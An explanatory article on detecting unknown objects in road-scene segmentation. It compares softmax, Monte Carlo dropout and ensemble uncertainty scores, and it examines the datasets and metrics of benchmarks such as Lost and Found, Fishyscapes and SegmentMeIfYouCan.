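# Unknown objects on the road: what segmentation benchmarks showed about softmax, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

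## What happens when a segmentation network meets an object it has no class for?

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed list of classes. In a driving system, the image comes from a camera on the car, and the classes are things like road, sidewalk, car and person. Planning software uses the resulting map of labels, along with data from any other sensors, to work out where the car can go.

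Neural networks segment road scenes well, but they can only assign classes from a fixed list. Ladders, mattresses and deer also turn up on roads, and nobody can list in advance every object that might. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, trace the problem to a closed-set assumption: engineers train the network to recognise a predefined set of categories, then put it in a car that will eventually encounter objects outside that set.

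Several public benchmarks test ways of spotting objects the network has no class for. Lost and Found, a dataset from 2016, has photographs of objects lying on German streets. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, and Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, added test images for comparing methods. Treating a low label probability as a sign of an unknown object takes the least computation, because the network already produces a probability with every label, but it often failed on the benchmarks.

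### The known classes and the void

Most of the tested networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images in detail, taking more than an hour and a half per image on average, and labeled another 20,000 more roughly.

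They had 30 classes to choose from. The evaluation counts 19 of these, which are the known classes. Six are vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), two are for people ("person" and "rider"), and eleven cover the street and its surroundings (road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign, traffic light, sky, terrain and vegetation). Eight others, including caravan and tunnel, were too rare to score.

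The last three belong to a category called void, which Cordts and colleagues used for everything that fits nowhere else. Void "dynamic" covers movable things such as trash bins, luggage, chairs and animals. Void "static" covers mountains, street lights and the backs of traffic signs, as well as areas too distant or hidden to identify. Void "ground" covers horizontal surfaces that are hard to classify otherwise. Annotators were also told to choose void whenever they were unsure.

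When Cordts and colleagues trained their own networks, they ignored void pixels, so these pixels produced no gradient, the signal that adjusts a network's weights. A suitcase on the pavement may well appear in a training image, but nothing corrects the network if it labels the suitcase "person" or "sidewalk".

### Probabilities that must sum to one

For each pixel the network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the 19 classes. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, the probability of that class is

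$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a toy network with three classes, road, car and person, outputs logits of 5, 2 and 1 for a pixel. Softmax converts these to 93.6% road, 4.7% car and 1.7% person. Subtracting 4 from every logit gives 1, −2 and −3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A pixel that matches no class well, but matches "road" least badly, can therefore get the same 93.6% as a pixel that matches "road" strongly.

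The network's 19 classes don't include "none of these", so the softmax has to divide the probability for each pixel of a crate or a deer among road, car, person and the other classes. This doesn't by itself force a confident answer. The softmax could give each class about 5%, which would make the pixel easy to flag.

In their opening illustration, Blum and colleagues gave a street image with a tiger in it to DeepLab-v3+, then one of the best segmentation networks available. The network labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence. Nothing in the resulting map looks wrong, because it shows a street with a person in it.

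Labelling a tiger "person" is a relatively safe mistake because a car should brake for a person, although software that predicts how pedestrians move will do badly on tigers. Labelling a crate "road" is worse, because planning software treats road as a surface to drive on. If that label comes with 99% probability and no other sensor contradicts it, nothing in the data indicates that the car should slow down. It is not clear how much an extra warning would help. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how detecting unknown objects affects planning, and they note that avoiding an animal calls for a different response from avoiding lost cargo.

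The extra warning is an anomaly score for each pixel, which should be higher where there is an unknown object. The system flags every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, the system will catch most unknown objects, such as crates, but will also brake for shadows. A higher threshold makes the driving smoother, but the car will occasionally hit an object that the system didn't flag.

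Deciding what to do with a map of uncertain pixels gets less attention than it deserves. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, a study of blood vessels in retinal images, Maganti (2026) complains that most medical imaging research stops at the map and gives no rule for what a clinician should do with it. A car at 50 km/h has fewer options than a clinic, which can at least pass a doubtful pixel to a human reader.

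### Anomalies, obstacles and snow

Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. The definition depends on what the object is, so a car in a colour that no training image contains is still a car and not an anomaly, while a tiger is an anomaly anywhere in the picture.

An obstacle is anything on the road that the car cannot drive over, whether or not its class is known. A crate in the lane is both an obstacle and an anomaly. A broken-down truck in the lane is only an obstacle, and a boat in a front garden is only an anomaly. A patch of fresh, darker asphalt is neither, because Chan and colleagues count road that merely looks different as drivable.

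They added obstacles as a separate task partly because the strict definition of an anomaly leaves some cases unclear. People can disagree about whether a rickshaw is a kind of car, but one standing in the lane is an obstacle either way. Void objects are also borderline. Luggage and trash bins belong to none of the 19 classes, but they appear in the training images, so they are not strictly new. Blum and colleagues therefore left the original void pixels out of the scoring when they pasted foreign objects into Cityscapes scenes.

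The terminology also varies. Shoeb and colleagues use "anomaly" for a rare example of something known, such as an odd type of vehicle, and "out-of-distribution" for a truly unknown object. The two benchmarks use both terms for unknown objects.

Both kinds of object are distinct from domain shift, which is a change of scenery, weather or camera between the training and test images without any new class. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow, so a snow-covered street is unfamiliar to a network trained on Cityscapes, even though everything in it may be road, car, building and sky.

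Changes in conditions much milder than snow can affect a network's accuracy. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on 500 of their images and tested it on different parts of the test set, which came from the same camera and recording campaign. They measured accuracy by overlap with hand-drawn labels. It was 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the year than on the test set as a whole, and they suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason. A follow-up was consistent with that guess, with accuracy 4.5 points higher on images from cold days and 0.9 points lower on images from warm days.

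A useful anomaly score has to rise for the deer but not for the snow. This is hard to achieve with a score that only measures the network's uncertainty, because both may well make the network uncertain. The distinction is also hard for human labelers. Where a strong domain shift made it unclear whether something belonged to a Cityscapes class, Chan and colleagues marked it void and excluded it from the evaluation.

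### Reading doubt from a single pass

The confidence baselines are anomaly scores that come straight from the network's own probabilities. The simplest takes the highest of the 19 probabilities and subtracts it from one:

$$s = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

The maximum softmax baseline scores each pixel as one minus the highest class probability. If the network gives "road" 99%, the score is 0.01. If it gives every class an equal probability, the score is about 0.95, the highest possible. The reasoning is that the highest probability should be lower when none of the classes fits the object.

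Softmax entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With natural logarithms, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.94, when all 19 classes have equal shares. It can distinguish pixels that have the same maximum softmax score. For example, two pixels might both have 60% for "road", with the other 40% going entirely to "sidewalk" in the first and spread evenly over eight classes in the second. The maximum softmax score, which is one minus the highest probability, is 0.4 for both, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first and 1.50 for the second. The first pixel looks like an ordinary kerb, where two known classes meet, while the second looks more like an object that partly resembles many classes.

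Neither score requires retraining or examples of unknown objects, and both take only one ordinary pass through the network, which is much of their appeal.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) had already warned, in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, that people often mistake softmax output for model confidence, and that a network can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high. They sketched a two-class problem with training data in one region and a test point far outside it. A single curve fitted to the data and extended to that point assigns it to one class with probability 1. But the data do not determine the curve that far away, and other plausible curves would give different answers. Passing the whole range of plausible curves through the softmax reflects this uncertainty much better.

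### Comparing several passes

In practice, this means getting more than one answer for the same image. Gal and Ghahramani did it with dropout, a common technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero during training so that the network does not fit its training data too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In their method, called Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times with different units switched off each time, and averaged the results. They argued mathematically that each pass amounts to a draw from an approximate distribution over the weights the network could have, given its training data.

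Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, applied Monte Carlo dropout to DeepLab-v3+. In theory a dropout layer should follow every hidden layer, but this made training such a large network prohibitively slow. They instead used four dropout layers in the middle of the network, each with a dropout rate of one half. Blum and colleagues copied this set-up for their benchmark, so they tested only a partial version of the method described in theory.

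An ensemble gets its several answers more directly, from separate networks. Researchers train these networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, then compare their outputs for the same image. Each extra network adds computation, because it must be trained and run in full.

Either way, each pixel now has $T$ sets of probabilities, one for each pass or network. Write $p_c^t$ for the probability of class $c$ in pass $t$, and $\bar p_c$ for its average over all the passes. The predictive entropy is the entropy of that average:

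$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

This measures the total uncertainty, and it can be high for two quite different reasons. Every pass may be unsure, or every pass may be sure of something different. Mutual information separates the second reason from the first by subtracting the average entropy of the single passes:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p^t)$$

What remains is a measure of disagreement. An example with two classes, road and person, and two passes shows how it behaves.

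| Probability of "road" in the two passes | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the single passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same predictive entropy. Mutual information is large in the second row, where the two passes contradict each other, but zero in the first, where both give the same undecided prediction. Maganti also notes that the measure is zero in such cases.

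Mukhoti and Gal print the formula correctly, but Blum and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both print the wrong sign before the last term, so their printed versions add the average entropy instead of subtracting it.

The difference is useful because there are two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. A blurred, distant pixel may not contain enough information to tell a pole from a tree trunk, and more training images would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data would reduce it. An unknown object should produce epistemic uncertainty, because no training example determined what the network should output there, so networks trained differently or with different units dropped should disagree. Mutual information is meant to capture only this kind. Predictive entropy mixes the two, so Shoeb and colleagues consider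 it unreliable for finding unknown objects, since a high value may only mean that part of a known object is ambiguous.

Shoeb and colleagues add that the two components of uncertainty are often strongly correlated in practice, which makes them very hard to separate. In 2018, Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales suggested that both notions make sense only for inputs that resemble the training data, and that a new kind of object calls for a third type of uncertainty.

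In the last row of the table, both passes give "road" 99%, so the predictive entropy is close to zero, the mutual information is exactly zero, and the anomaly score based on maximum softmax is 0.01 for either pass. If those pixels belong to a crate, none of the confidence baselines will flag it at any sensible threshold, and thirty more passes will not help if they give the same answer.

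## What do the benchmark images contain?

Testing whether a network labels a crate as "road" with 99% confidence requires pictures of crates on roads. Ordinary driving footage contains very few, so researchers have put objects on the road themselves, pasted them into existing photographs, searched the web for pictures of them, or treated a familiar class such as bicycles as unknown. These shortcuts left flaws in the data, some of which affect what a score means.

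### Lost and Found

For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) put the objects on the road themselves. They wanted to detect lost cargo, and they cite a 2004 American estimate of 25,000 crashes a year due to road debris. Their objects include a wooden pallet, a football, a car tyre, a length of square timber and a child's ride-on toy car. They recorded 112 video sequences at 13 locations with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures at once from slightly different positions. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023), the locations are in greater Stuttgart, typically in housing areas, industrial areas and parking lots.

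Annotators labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. They traced the objects carefully and the road surface only roughly, and left everything else blank.

Pinggera and colleagues intended the images for evaluating their own stereo method, not segmentation networks. For each small patch of the image, the method tested whether a roughly level surface (free road) or an upright one (an obstacle) better explained the difference between the left and right pictures. It used only the greyscale images and could find objects as low as 5 cm at a distance of 20 m. The evaluation left out some even flatter objects, such as a thin piece of wood, as harmless.

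This method doesn't need to know what an object is, so it made sense to include children and bicycles among the obstacles a car must avoid. The labels became a problem when other researchers reused the images to test anomaly detection, because "person" and "bicycle" are both known classes. A network that labels a child "person" with 99% probability is right, but the dataset marks the child as an object that the network should have flagged. Chan and colleagues point out that the labels are also inconsistent, because children count as anomalies and other people don't. They removed the images with children or bicycles, along with some invalid annotations, which cut the test part from 1,203 images to 1,043.

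Published counts of the objects range from 9 to 42. Pinggera and colleagues count 37 obstacle types, 28 of which appear in the training part and nine only in the test part. Bogdoll and colleagues count 42, but their list includes humans and a category of "random non-hazards". The harmless flat objects may well account for the extra five.

The count of nine comes from Chan and colleagues, who do not explain it. It could refer to the nine types that appear only in the test part, which Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, single out as the reason the dataset suits anomaly segmentation. But Chan and colleagues may instead have grouped similar objects into broad categories. This seems more likely, because their count drops from nine to seven once children and bicycles are removed, and it is also seven for the Fishyscapes selection from the same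 recordings. The dataset's website had a table of labels that might settle the question, but the site is down, according to the unofficial copy at Hugging Face's *lost and found*.

The number of images is uncertain. Pinggera and colleagues report 1,068 test frames, but the released version in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue has 1,203. The catalogue's description still gives the old total of 2,104 for the whole dataset.

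The images are less varied than either number suggests. Many are neighbouring frames from the same approach to the same object, and Chan and colleagues show a test sequence of 18 frames in which several are nearly identical. A method that misses the object in one of these frames will probably miss it in the others too.

### Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues built one of their three datasets from these recordings. The original labels covered only the objects and the road, so they could only be used to test whether a method gives a box a higher score than asphalt. That is fairly easy because the two have different textures. Comparing the box with buildings is harder, so Blum and colleagues labelled the rest of each image, marking every pixel as object, known background or void. They dropped the sequences with children or bikes and the images without any object, and thinned out repetitive frames.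 This left 100 public images and 275 hidden ones, taken at different locations.

The camera set-up was the same as for Cityscapes, so a new camera can't explain a poor score, but new scenery might. Blum and colleagues call the street scenery "very different" from that of Cityscapes because it consists of small residential streets, industrial areas and large parking lots, while Chan and colleagues say that the surroundings do not differ considerably. They are probably using different standards of comparison, since a parking lot near Stuttgart differs from a city street, but much less than a dirt road with an elephant on it does. Unfamiliar surroundings may still cause false alarms in these images.

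The second dataset, Fishyscapes Static, is artificial. Blum and colleagues cut objects out of Pascal VOC, a general collection of labelled photographs, and pasted them into Cityscapes street scenes. They used twelve classes that Cityscapes does not contain:

- six kinds of animal (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep)
- aeroplanes and boats
- bottles, chairs, sofas and television monitors

A program chose the size and position of each object at random, except that mammals were more likely to appear in the lower half of the picture and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. It adjusted the objects to look more like Cityscapes images but did not match their shadows or lighting to the scene. There are 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones.

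Pasting objects into images gives exact labels with almost no effort and allows any number of new objects. It also leaves traces, such as cut-out edges or the wrong lighting. A method might learn to detect these and do well on Static without being any better at spotting a real crate. Blum and colleagues included the Lost and Found images, which have no pasted objects, partly to check for this.

Some images also have synthetic fog added to the background, which makes the task harder and blocks a way of cheating. The original Cityscapes photographs are public, so a program could look up the matching photograph and subtract it from the test image, leaving only the pasted object. With fog, the background differs from the original as well. But the fog covers only the known parts of the picture, so a pasted dog presumably stays sharp in a foggy street, and a method could use that difference to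 detect it.

The benchmark keeps some test images hidden so that developers cannot tailor a method to the objects in them. Nobody can say what the correct uncertainty for a pixel is, so the benchmark measures uncertainty indirectly, by how well it separates unknown objects from known ones. If all the images were public, a developer could train an ordinary classifier to tell sheep and sofas from streets. The classifier would score well but might be useless on a mattress, and its score would not distinguish it from a method that recognises unfamiliar objects in general.

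Blum and colleagues therefore released only the small public sets, for adjusting settings and not for training. No object in the public part of Static appears in the hidden part. Participants submit an executable program instead of results, and the organisers run it on images that the participants never see.

Because the organisers have the programs, they can also run them again on images made after the programs were submitted. The third dataset, Fishyscapes Web, uses this approach. A script searches the internet by keyword for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds and pastes them into Cityscapes scenes. The only manual step is removing unsuitable pictures, such as ones with decorative borders. Blum and colleagues planned a new edition every three months and reported results for March and June 2019.

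Testing methods on new objects that appear after submission is about as close as a benchmark can get to what a car faces on the road. But for the June edition, Blum and colleagues also improved the pasting by adding motion blur, blur that depends on distance, and a glow that imitates overexposure. Some methods scored much lower in June, which the organisers put down to the new pasting. Because the objects and the pasting changed together, we can't tell from the comparison how much the new objects mattered.

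### CAOS

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced another benchmark in 2019, called CAOS (Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation). One of its two datasets, BDD-Anomaly, uses existing photographs from BDD100K, a large labelled collection of American driving images, without pasting anything into them. They moved every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training data into a test set of 810 images, where those three classes count as anomalies. The test images show real traffic, sometimes at night or in rain or snow.

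Chan and colleagues object that all three classes are in Cityscapes. Lost and Found has the same problem with bicycles, but here it affects the entire dataset. They also found ordinary objects mislabelled as "train" or "bicycle", and they ran no experiments on the dataset.

The first objection applies only to networks trained on Cityscapes. A network trained on BDD-Anomaly's own reduced training set has no motorcycle class, so a motorcycle is a fair test for it, but its score can't be compared with scores on the other benchmarks. The wrong labels are a problem for any network.

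The other CAOS dataset, StreetHazards, comes from the driving simulator CARLA. It has 1,500 test images from two virtual towns that do not appear in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues inserted 250 different objects into these images, far more than any of the photographic datasets contain. Bogdoll and colleagues note that most of the objects are in places that don't matter for driving, and Chan and colleagues doubt that synthetic images represent real roads.

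### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues wanted real photographs with more variety, so they built two datasets. One of them, RoadAnomaly21, has 100 photographs from the web, each showing a different scene. Of these, 32 come from a collection that Krzysztof Lis and colleagues published in 2019, and the rest are new. The photographs contain anomalies of 26 types, which can appear anywhere in the picture and were not placed there for the benchmark. Animals are the most common. They are the only anomalies in 59 images, while 23 images have only unusual vehicles such as tractors or jet skis, seven have both, and 11 have other things, such as tents and traffic cones.

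Annotators marked anything they could not clearly assign to one of the 19 known classes as "anomaly". Mountains, water in the background and street lights also fit no class, but they are of little interest on a road, so they count as void and are not scored. At least three people reviewed every labelled image.

This is more consistent than the labelling of Lost and Found, but it still depends on judgement. Rickshaws, for example, count as anomalous vehicles, so a network that confidently labels one "car" scores worse, even though many people would accept that label.

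The photographs in RoadAnomaly21 come from all over the world and from many kinds of cameras, so the road and buildings, as well as an object such as an elephant, may be unfamiliar to a network trained on German streets. This resembles what a car would face in a new country, but it makes failures harder to explain, because a high anomaly score on the background may be due to the unfamiliar scenery.

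RoadObstacle21 is more similar to Lost and Found. Chan and colleagues took 222 new photographs of objects on roads in Germany and Switzerland and added 105 from an earlier project. The 327 images contain 31 types of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Images of the same scene differ noticeably in lighting or in distance to the object.

This dataset labels road pixels "not obstacle", anything surrounded by road "obstacle", and everything else void. Void pixels aren't scored, so scoring is simple and methods aren't penalized for flagging an odd building. The drawback is that the benchmark supplies the outline of the road, which a car has to find itself. An error in that outline could hide an obstacle or produce a false one.

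The images show roads of grey asphalt, gravel and bricks, as well as motorways, cracked asphalt beside snow, wet leaves, and sunlight reflected off a wet surface. All of these count as drivable, so a method that flags any road unlike those in Cityscapes will produce many false alarms. The Lost and Found images can hardly test for this problem. The main scores exclude an extra set of images taken at night and in snowstorms because the domain shift is so large. Chan and colleagues report 85 images in this set, while Bogdoll and colleagues report 55.

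Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that are also anomalies for RoadObstacle21, although known objects can be obstacles too. The dataset has no stopped cars or fallen bicycles, so a good score on it is no evidence that a method would find a known object in the lane. This choice makes the comparison fairer for anomaly methods, which are designed to give known objects a low score.

Both datasets keep their test labels private. Participants download the images, run their own methods and upload the results for scoring. This is easier to organise than collecting programs, which Fishyscapes does, but it is less strict because participants can see the test images. They could, for example, label the 100 photographs of RoadAnomaly21 by hand and train on them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that methods may end up fitted to the benchmark even without the labels. They released 10 labelled images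 for one dataset and 30 for the other so that participants can check their code, and they advise against tuning on them.

### How the datasets compare

Chan and colleagues counted the pixels, scenes and object types in most of these datasets. "Anomalous pixels" in the table includes obstacles, and the percentages are shares of all pixels, including void pixels.

| Dataset | Images | Anomalous pixels | Scenes | Object types |
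|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test part | 1,203 | 0.12% | 13 | 9 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | 100 | 0.23% | 12 | 7 |
| BDD-Anomaly, test part | 810 | 0.83% | 810 | 3 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 13.83% | 100 | 26 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 0.12% | 8 | 31 |

Two of the scene counts conflict with other figures. The 13 for Lost and Found matches the total for the whole dataset, but Pinggera and colleagues put only five of those locations in the test part. If five is correct, the largest set of images in the table comes from the fewest places. RoadObstacle21 has eight scenes in this comparison but seven in the breakdown by road surface, where the seven groups add up to all 327 images.

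Fishyscapes Static is not in the comparison. Based on Blum and colleagues' pixel counts, the pasted objects cover about 2% of its image area, far more than the real objects cover in the photographs from Stuttgart.

The benchmarks differ most in the size of their objects. An average obstacle in the Lost and Found test images takes up 0.08% of the picture, or about 1,700 pixels, equivalent to a square of roughly 41 by 41 pixels in an image 2,048 pixels wide. An average anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 takes up about 4%, roughly fifty times as much, and the largest fills more than a third of its picture. A method that is good at detecting objects this large may still miss a piece of timber in the distance, and the reverse may also be true.

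Sizes also vary within a single dataset. The smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 18 pixels and the largest 77,435. If a score counts pixels, finding the largest obstacle adds as much to it as finding about 4,300 obstacles the size of the smallest.

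## How is a method scored, and what would guessing score?

Scoring a method starts with counting the pixels that it flags at a given threshold. Let TP (true positives) be the number of anomalous pixels that the method flags, FP (false positives) the number of normal pixels that it flags, and FN (false negatives) the number of anomalous pixels that it misses. Two ratios describe the result:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

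Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unknown object. Recall is the share of the unknown objects' pixels that the method flagged. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Void pixels count towards neither.

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose an image has ten pixels, two of them anomalous, and a method gives those two the highest and fourth-highest scores. Precision is 1/1 at the first anomalous pixel and 2/4 at the second, so the AP is the average of the two, 75%. AP depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

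Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of all test images before computing the curve, rather than averaging over images. This makes the test harder because one threshold has to work for every image. A method that scores all gravel higher than all asphalt will lose AP even if the obstacle stands out clearly in each image.

### The AP of a random guess

If a program gives every pixel a random score, the pixels above any threshold are a random sample of the image. About the same share of them is anomalous at every threshold, so precision stays level as recall rises. The area under the precision-recall curve is then the share of anomalous pixels among those evaluated. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the same rule for classifiers in general. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing, includes a short program that confirms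 it with a thousand rounds of random scores.

Chan and colleagues published the pixel shares needed to calculate what guessing would score on each dataset. In RoadObstacle21, for example, obstacles cover 0.12% of the image area, and 60.8% is void and isn't scored. Guessing would therefore score 0.12 divided by the remaining 39.20, or about 0.3%.

| Dataset | Anomalous pixels | Normal pixels | AP of a random guess |
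|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.12% | 39.08% | 0.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 13.83% | 82.17% | 14.4% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | 0.23% | 81.13% | 0.3% |
| Lost and Found, test part without children and bicycles | 0.12% | 15.31% | 0.8% |

In Blum and colleagues' results for the hidden Fishyscapes images, random guessing scored an AP of 0.3% on Lost and Found, 2.5% on Static, and 2.6% and 2.8% on the two Web editions.

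An AP means little without the dataset's name. An AP of 15% is about fifty times the guessing level on RoadObstacle21 but hardly better than guessing on RoadAnomaly21. A method can do worse than guessing if it tends to give unknown objects lower anomaly scores than the road around them.

### Why the benchmarks avoid ROC

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is a more familiar way to compare classifiers. It plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of normal pixels that the method flags. The area under the curve is the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 on any dataset, which makes the area easier to interpret than AP.

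Blum and colleagues consider ROC metrics unsuitable because normal pixels far outnumber those of unknown objects. RoadObstacle21 has about 326 normal pixels for every obstacle pixel. A method that scored 1% of the normal pixels above every obstacle pixel and the other 99% below would have a ROC area of 0.99, which looks almost perfect. But its AP would be only about 13%, and at a threshold low enough to catch every obstacle pixel, more than three quarters of the flagged pixels would be false positives.

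Saito and Rehmsmeier make the same point with twenty items. A classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% has a precision of 60% if ten of the items are positive, but only 33% if five are. Those two rates, which the ROC curve plots, are the same in both cases.

Not everyone accepts that imbalance is a reason to prefer AP. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, call the general claim wrong and show how the two areas are related:

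$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[F(t)\right] \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen anomalous pixel, $F(t)$ is the false positive rate when the threshold is $t$, $q(t)$ is the share of all evaluated pixels that score above $t$, and $\pi$ is the share of evaluated pixels that are anomalous. For a random guess, $F$ and $q$ are equal, so the second formula gives an AP of $\pi$, as before.

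AP differs from the ROC area because it divides by $q(t)$, which is small at high thresholds. False positives near the top of the ranking therefore count for more in AP, while the ROC area weights all false positives equally. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how harmful the errors are. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, they argue, a metric should give the most credit for correcting mistakes at low scores.

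The car is most likely to hit an obstacle that has a very low score, but raising that score improves AP the least. The ROC area would not give such obstacles extra weight either, and false alarms also matter, because a car that constantly brakes for shadows is useless. AP seems a reasonable main score as long as another measure checks the low end of the ranking.

### FPR95 and a worked example

The benchmarks use FPR95, the false positive rate when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. Lower is better. Random guessing would score 95%, because it has to flag 95% of all pixels to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

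Maximum softmax has an FPR95 of 16.6% on RoadObstacle21. That may sound tolerable next to 95%, but the road is much larger than the obstacles. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 2,073,600 pixels. With the dataset's average shares, about 810,000 of them are normal road and about 2,490 belong to obstacles. The threshold then flags:

- 95% of the obstacle pixels, or about 2,400
- 16.6% of the road pixels, or about 134,500

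Precision is about 1.7%, so the method flags 57 wrong pixels for every correct one. Together, the wrong pixels cover a sixth of the road, and a planner that treated them all as obstacles could hardly drive. For half of the flagged pixels to be correct at this recall, the FPR95 would have to be below 0.3%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the few obstacle pixels with the lowest scores, so a method can have a good AP and a very bad FPR95. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, a method called LR has an AP of 83.7% on the filtered Lost and Found images and an FPR95 of 100%, the worst possible. LR scores whole segments of the image, and can miss an object entirely if it doesn't propose a segment there. Presumably more than 5% of the obstacle pixels shared the lowest score, so catching 95% of them would mean flagging the entire road.

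The other 5% of the anomalous pixels can go undetected without affecting the score. Over 327 images of the size above, this 5% is about 41,000 pixels, enough to cover a hundred obstacles of 20 by 20 pixels. The dataset has only 388 obstacles.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

AP and FPR95 count pixels, so a method that finds one large object can score well even if it misses many small ones. In a test set with one obstacle of 40,000 pixels and 99 obstacles of 100 pixels each, a method that finds only the large one has a pixel recall of 80%.

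Chan and colleagues sorted the objects in their two datasets into eight groups by size and counted those on which a method flagged no pixels. These complete misses were most common among the smallest objects. Objects that look small in a road image are often far away, which is when a warning would be most useful.

They therefore added scores that count components. A component is a set of connected pixels with the same label, where each pixel connects to its eight neighbours. The usual way to compare a true region with a predicted one is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Chan and colleagues use an adjusted version, sIoU:

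$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat K(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

Here $k$ is a true region, $\hat K(k)$ is the union of all predicted regions that touch it, and $A(k)$ is the set of pixels in the other true regions. Removing $A(k)$ avoids penalising a method for covering two neighbouring objects with one patch.

For example, a method might flag two crates of 100 pixels each, and the 10-pixel gap between them, as a single region. The ordinary IoU for each crate is 100/210, or 48%. The adjusted IoU leaves the other crate out of the denominator, which gives 100/110, or 91%. Chan and colleagues reason that a car needs to know where the obstacles are more than how many there are.

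False alarms need a separate measure. Component precision is the share of a predicted region's pixels that lie on true objects. For a chosen overlap threshold $\tau$, a true region counts as found if its sIoU is above $\tau$ and as missed otherwise. A predicted region counts as false if its component precision is $\tau$ or less. With TP, FN and FP now standing for regions found, missed and falsely reported, the component F1 is

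$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

At an overlap threshold of $\tau = 0.5$ on RoadObstacle21, maximum softmax finds 62 of the 388 obstacles, misses 326 and marks 1,503 false regions, between four and five per image. Its F1 is (2 × 62) / (2 × 62 + 326 + 1,503), or 6.3%. The F1 falls as the threshold gets stricter, from 13.2% at 0.25, where the method finds 133 obstacles, to 1.7% at 0.75, where it finds 16. The main score, the average F1 over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75, is 6.9%.

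Component F1 solves the problem of size, but it counts a false region covering half the road the same as a false fleck or a missed obstacle. It also penalizes loose outlines heavily. If a method flags a patch that covers a whole crate but is three times as large, the overlap and the precision are both 33%. At $\tau = 0.5$ this counts as both a missed obstacle and a false alarm, although a car would have been right to brake for the patch.

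Allowing merged objects is also a choice. For *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark built on the images of SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes, annotators labelled every object separately, even within a group. Its instance scores measure whether a method can separate the objects. The distinction could matter for two animals running in different directions, but not for two crates.

### Choosing the threshold with the answers in hand

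*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) treats the component scores as its main comparison because a car needs a chosen threshold to detect obstacles, whereas AP can be calculated without choosing one.

The component scores, however, use a threshold that a car couldn't find on the road, because finding it requires the test labels. By default, Chan and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest pixel F1 (the best balance of precision and recall) on the test images. FPR95 has the same problem, since finding the threshold at which a method catches 95% of the anomalies requires knowing where they all are.

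Chan and colleagues tested how much their default threshold affects the results by trying others. For most of the methods they tried, the default came close to the best possible component F1. The largest gap was 4.1 percentage points, for maximum softmax on RoadObstacle21, where even the ideal threshold would give an average F1 of only about 11%. The default is therefore a fair basis for comparing methods, but the resulting scores don't measure how well a method would do with a threshold set in advance.

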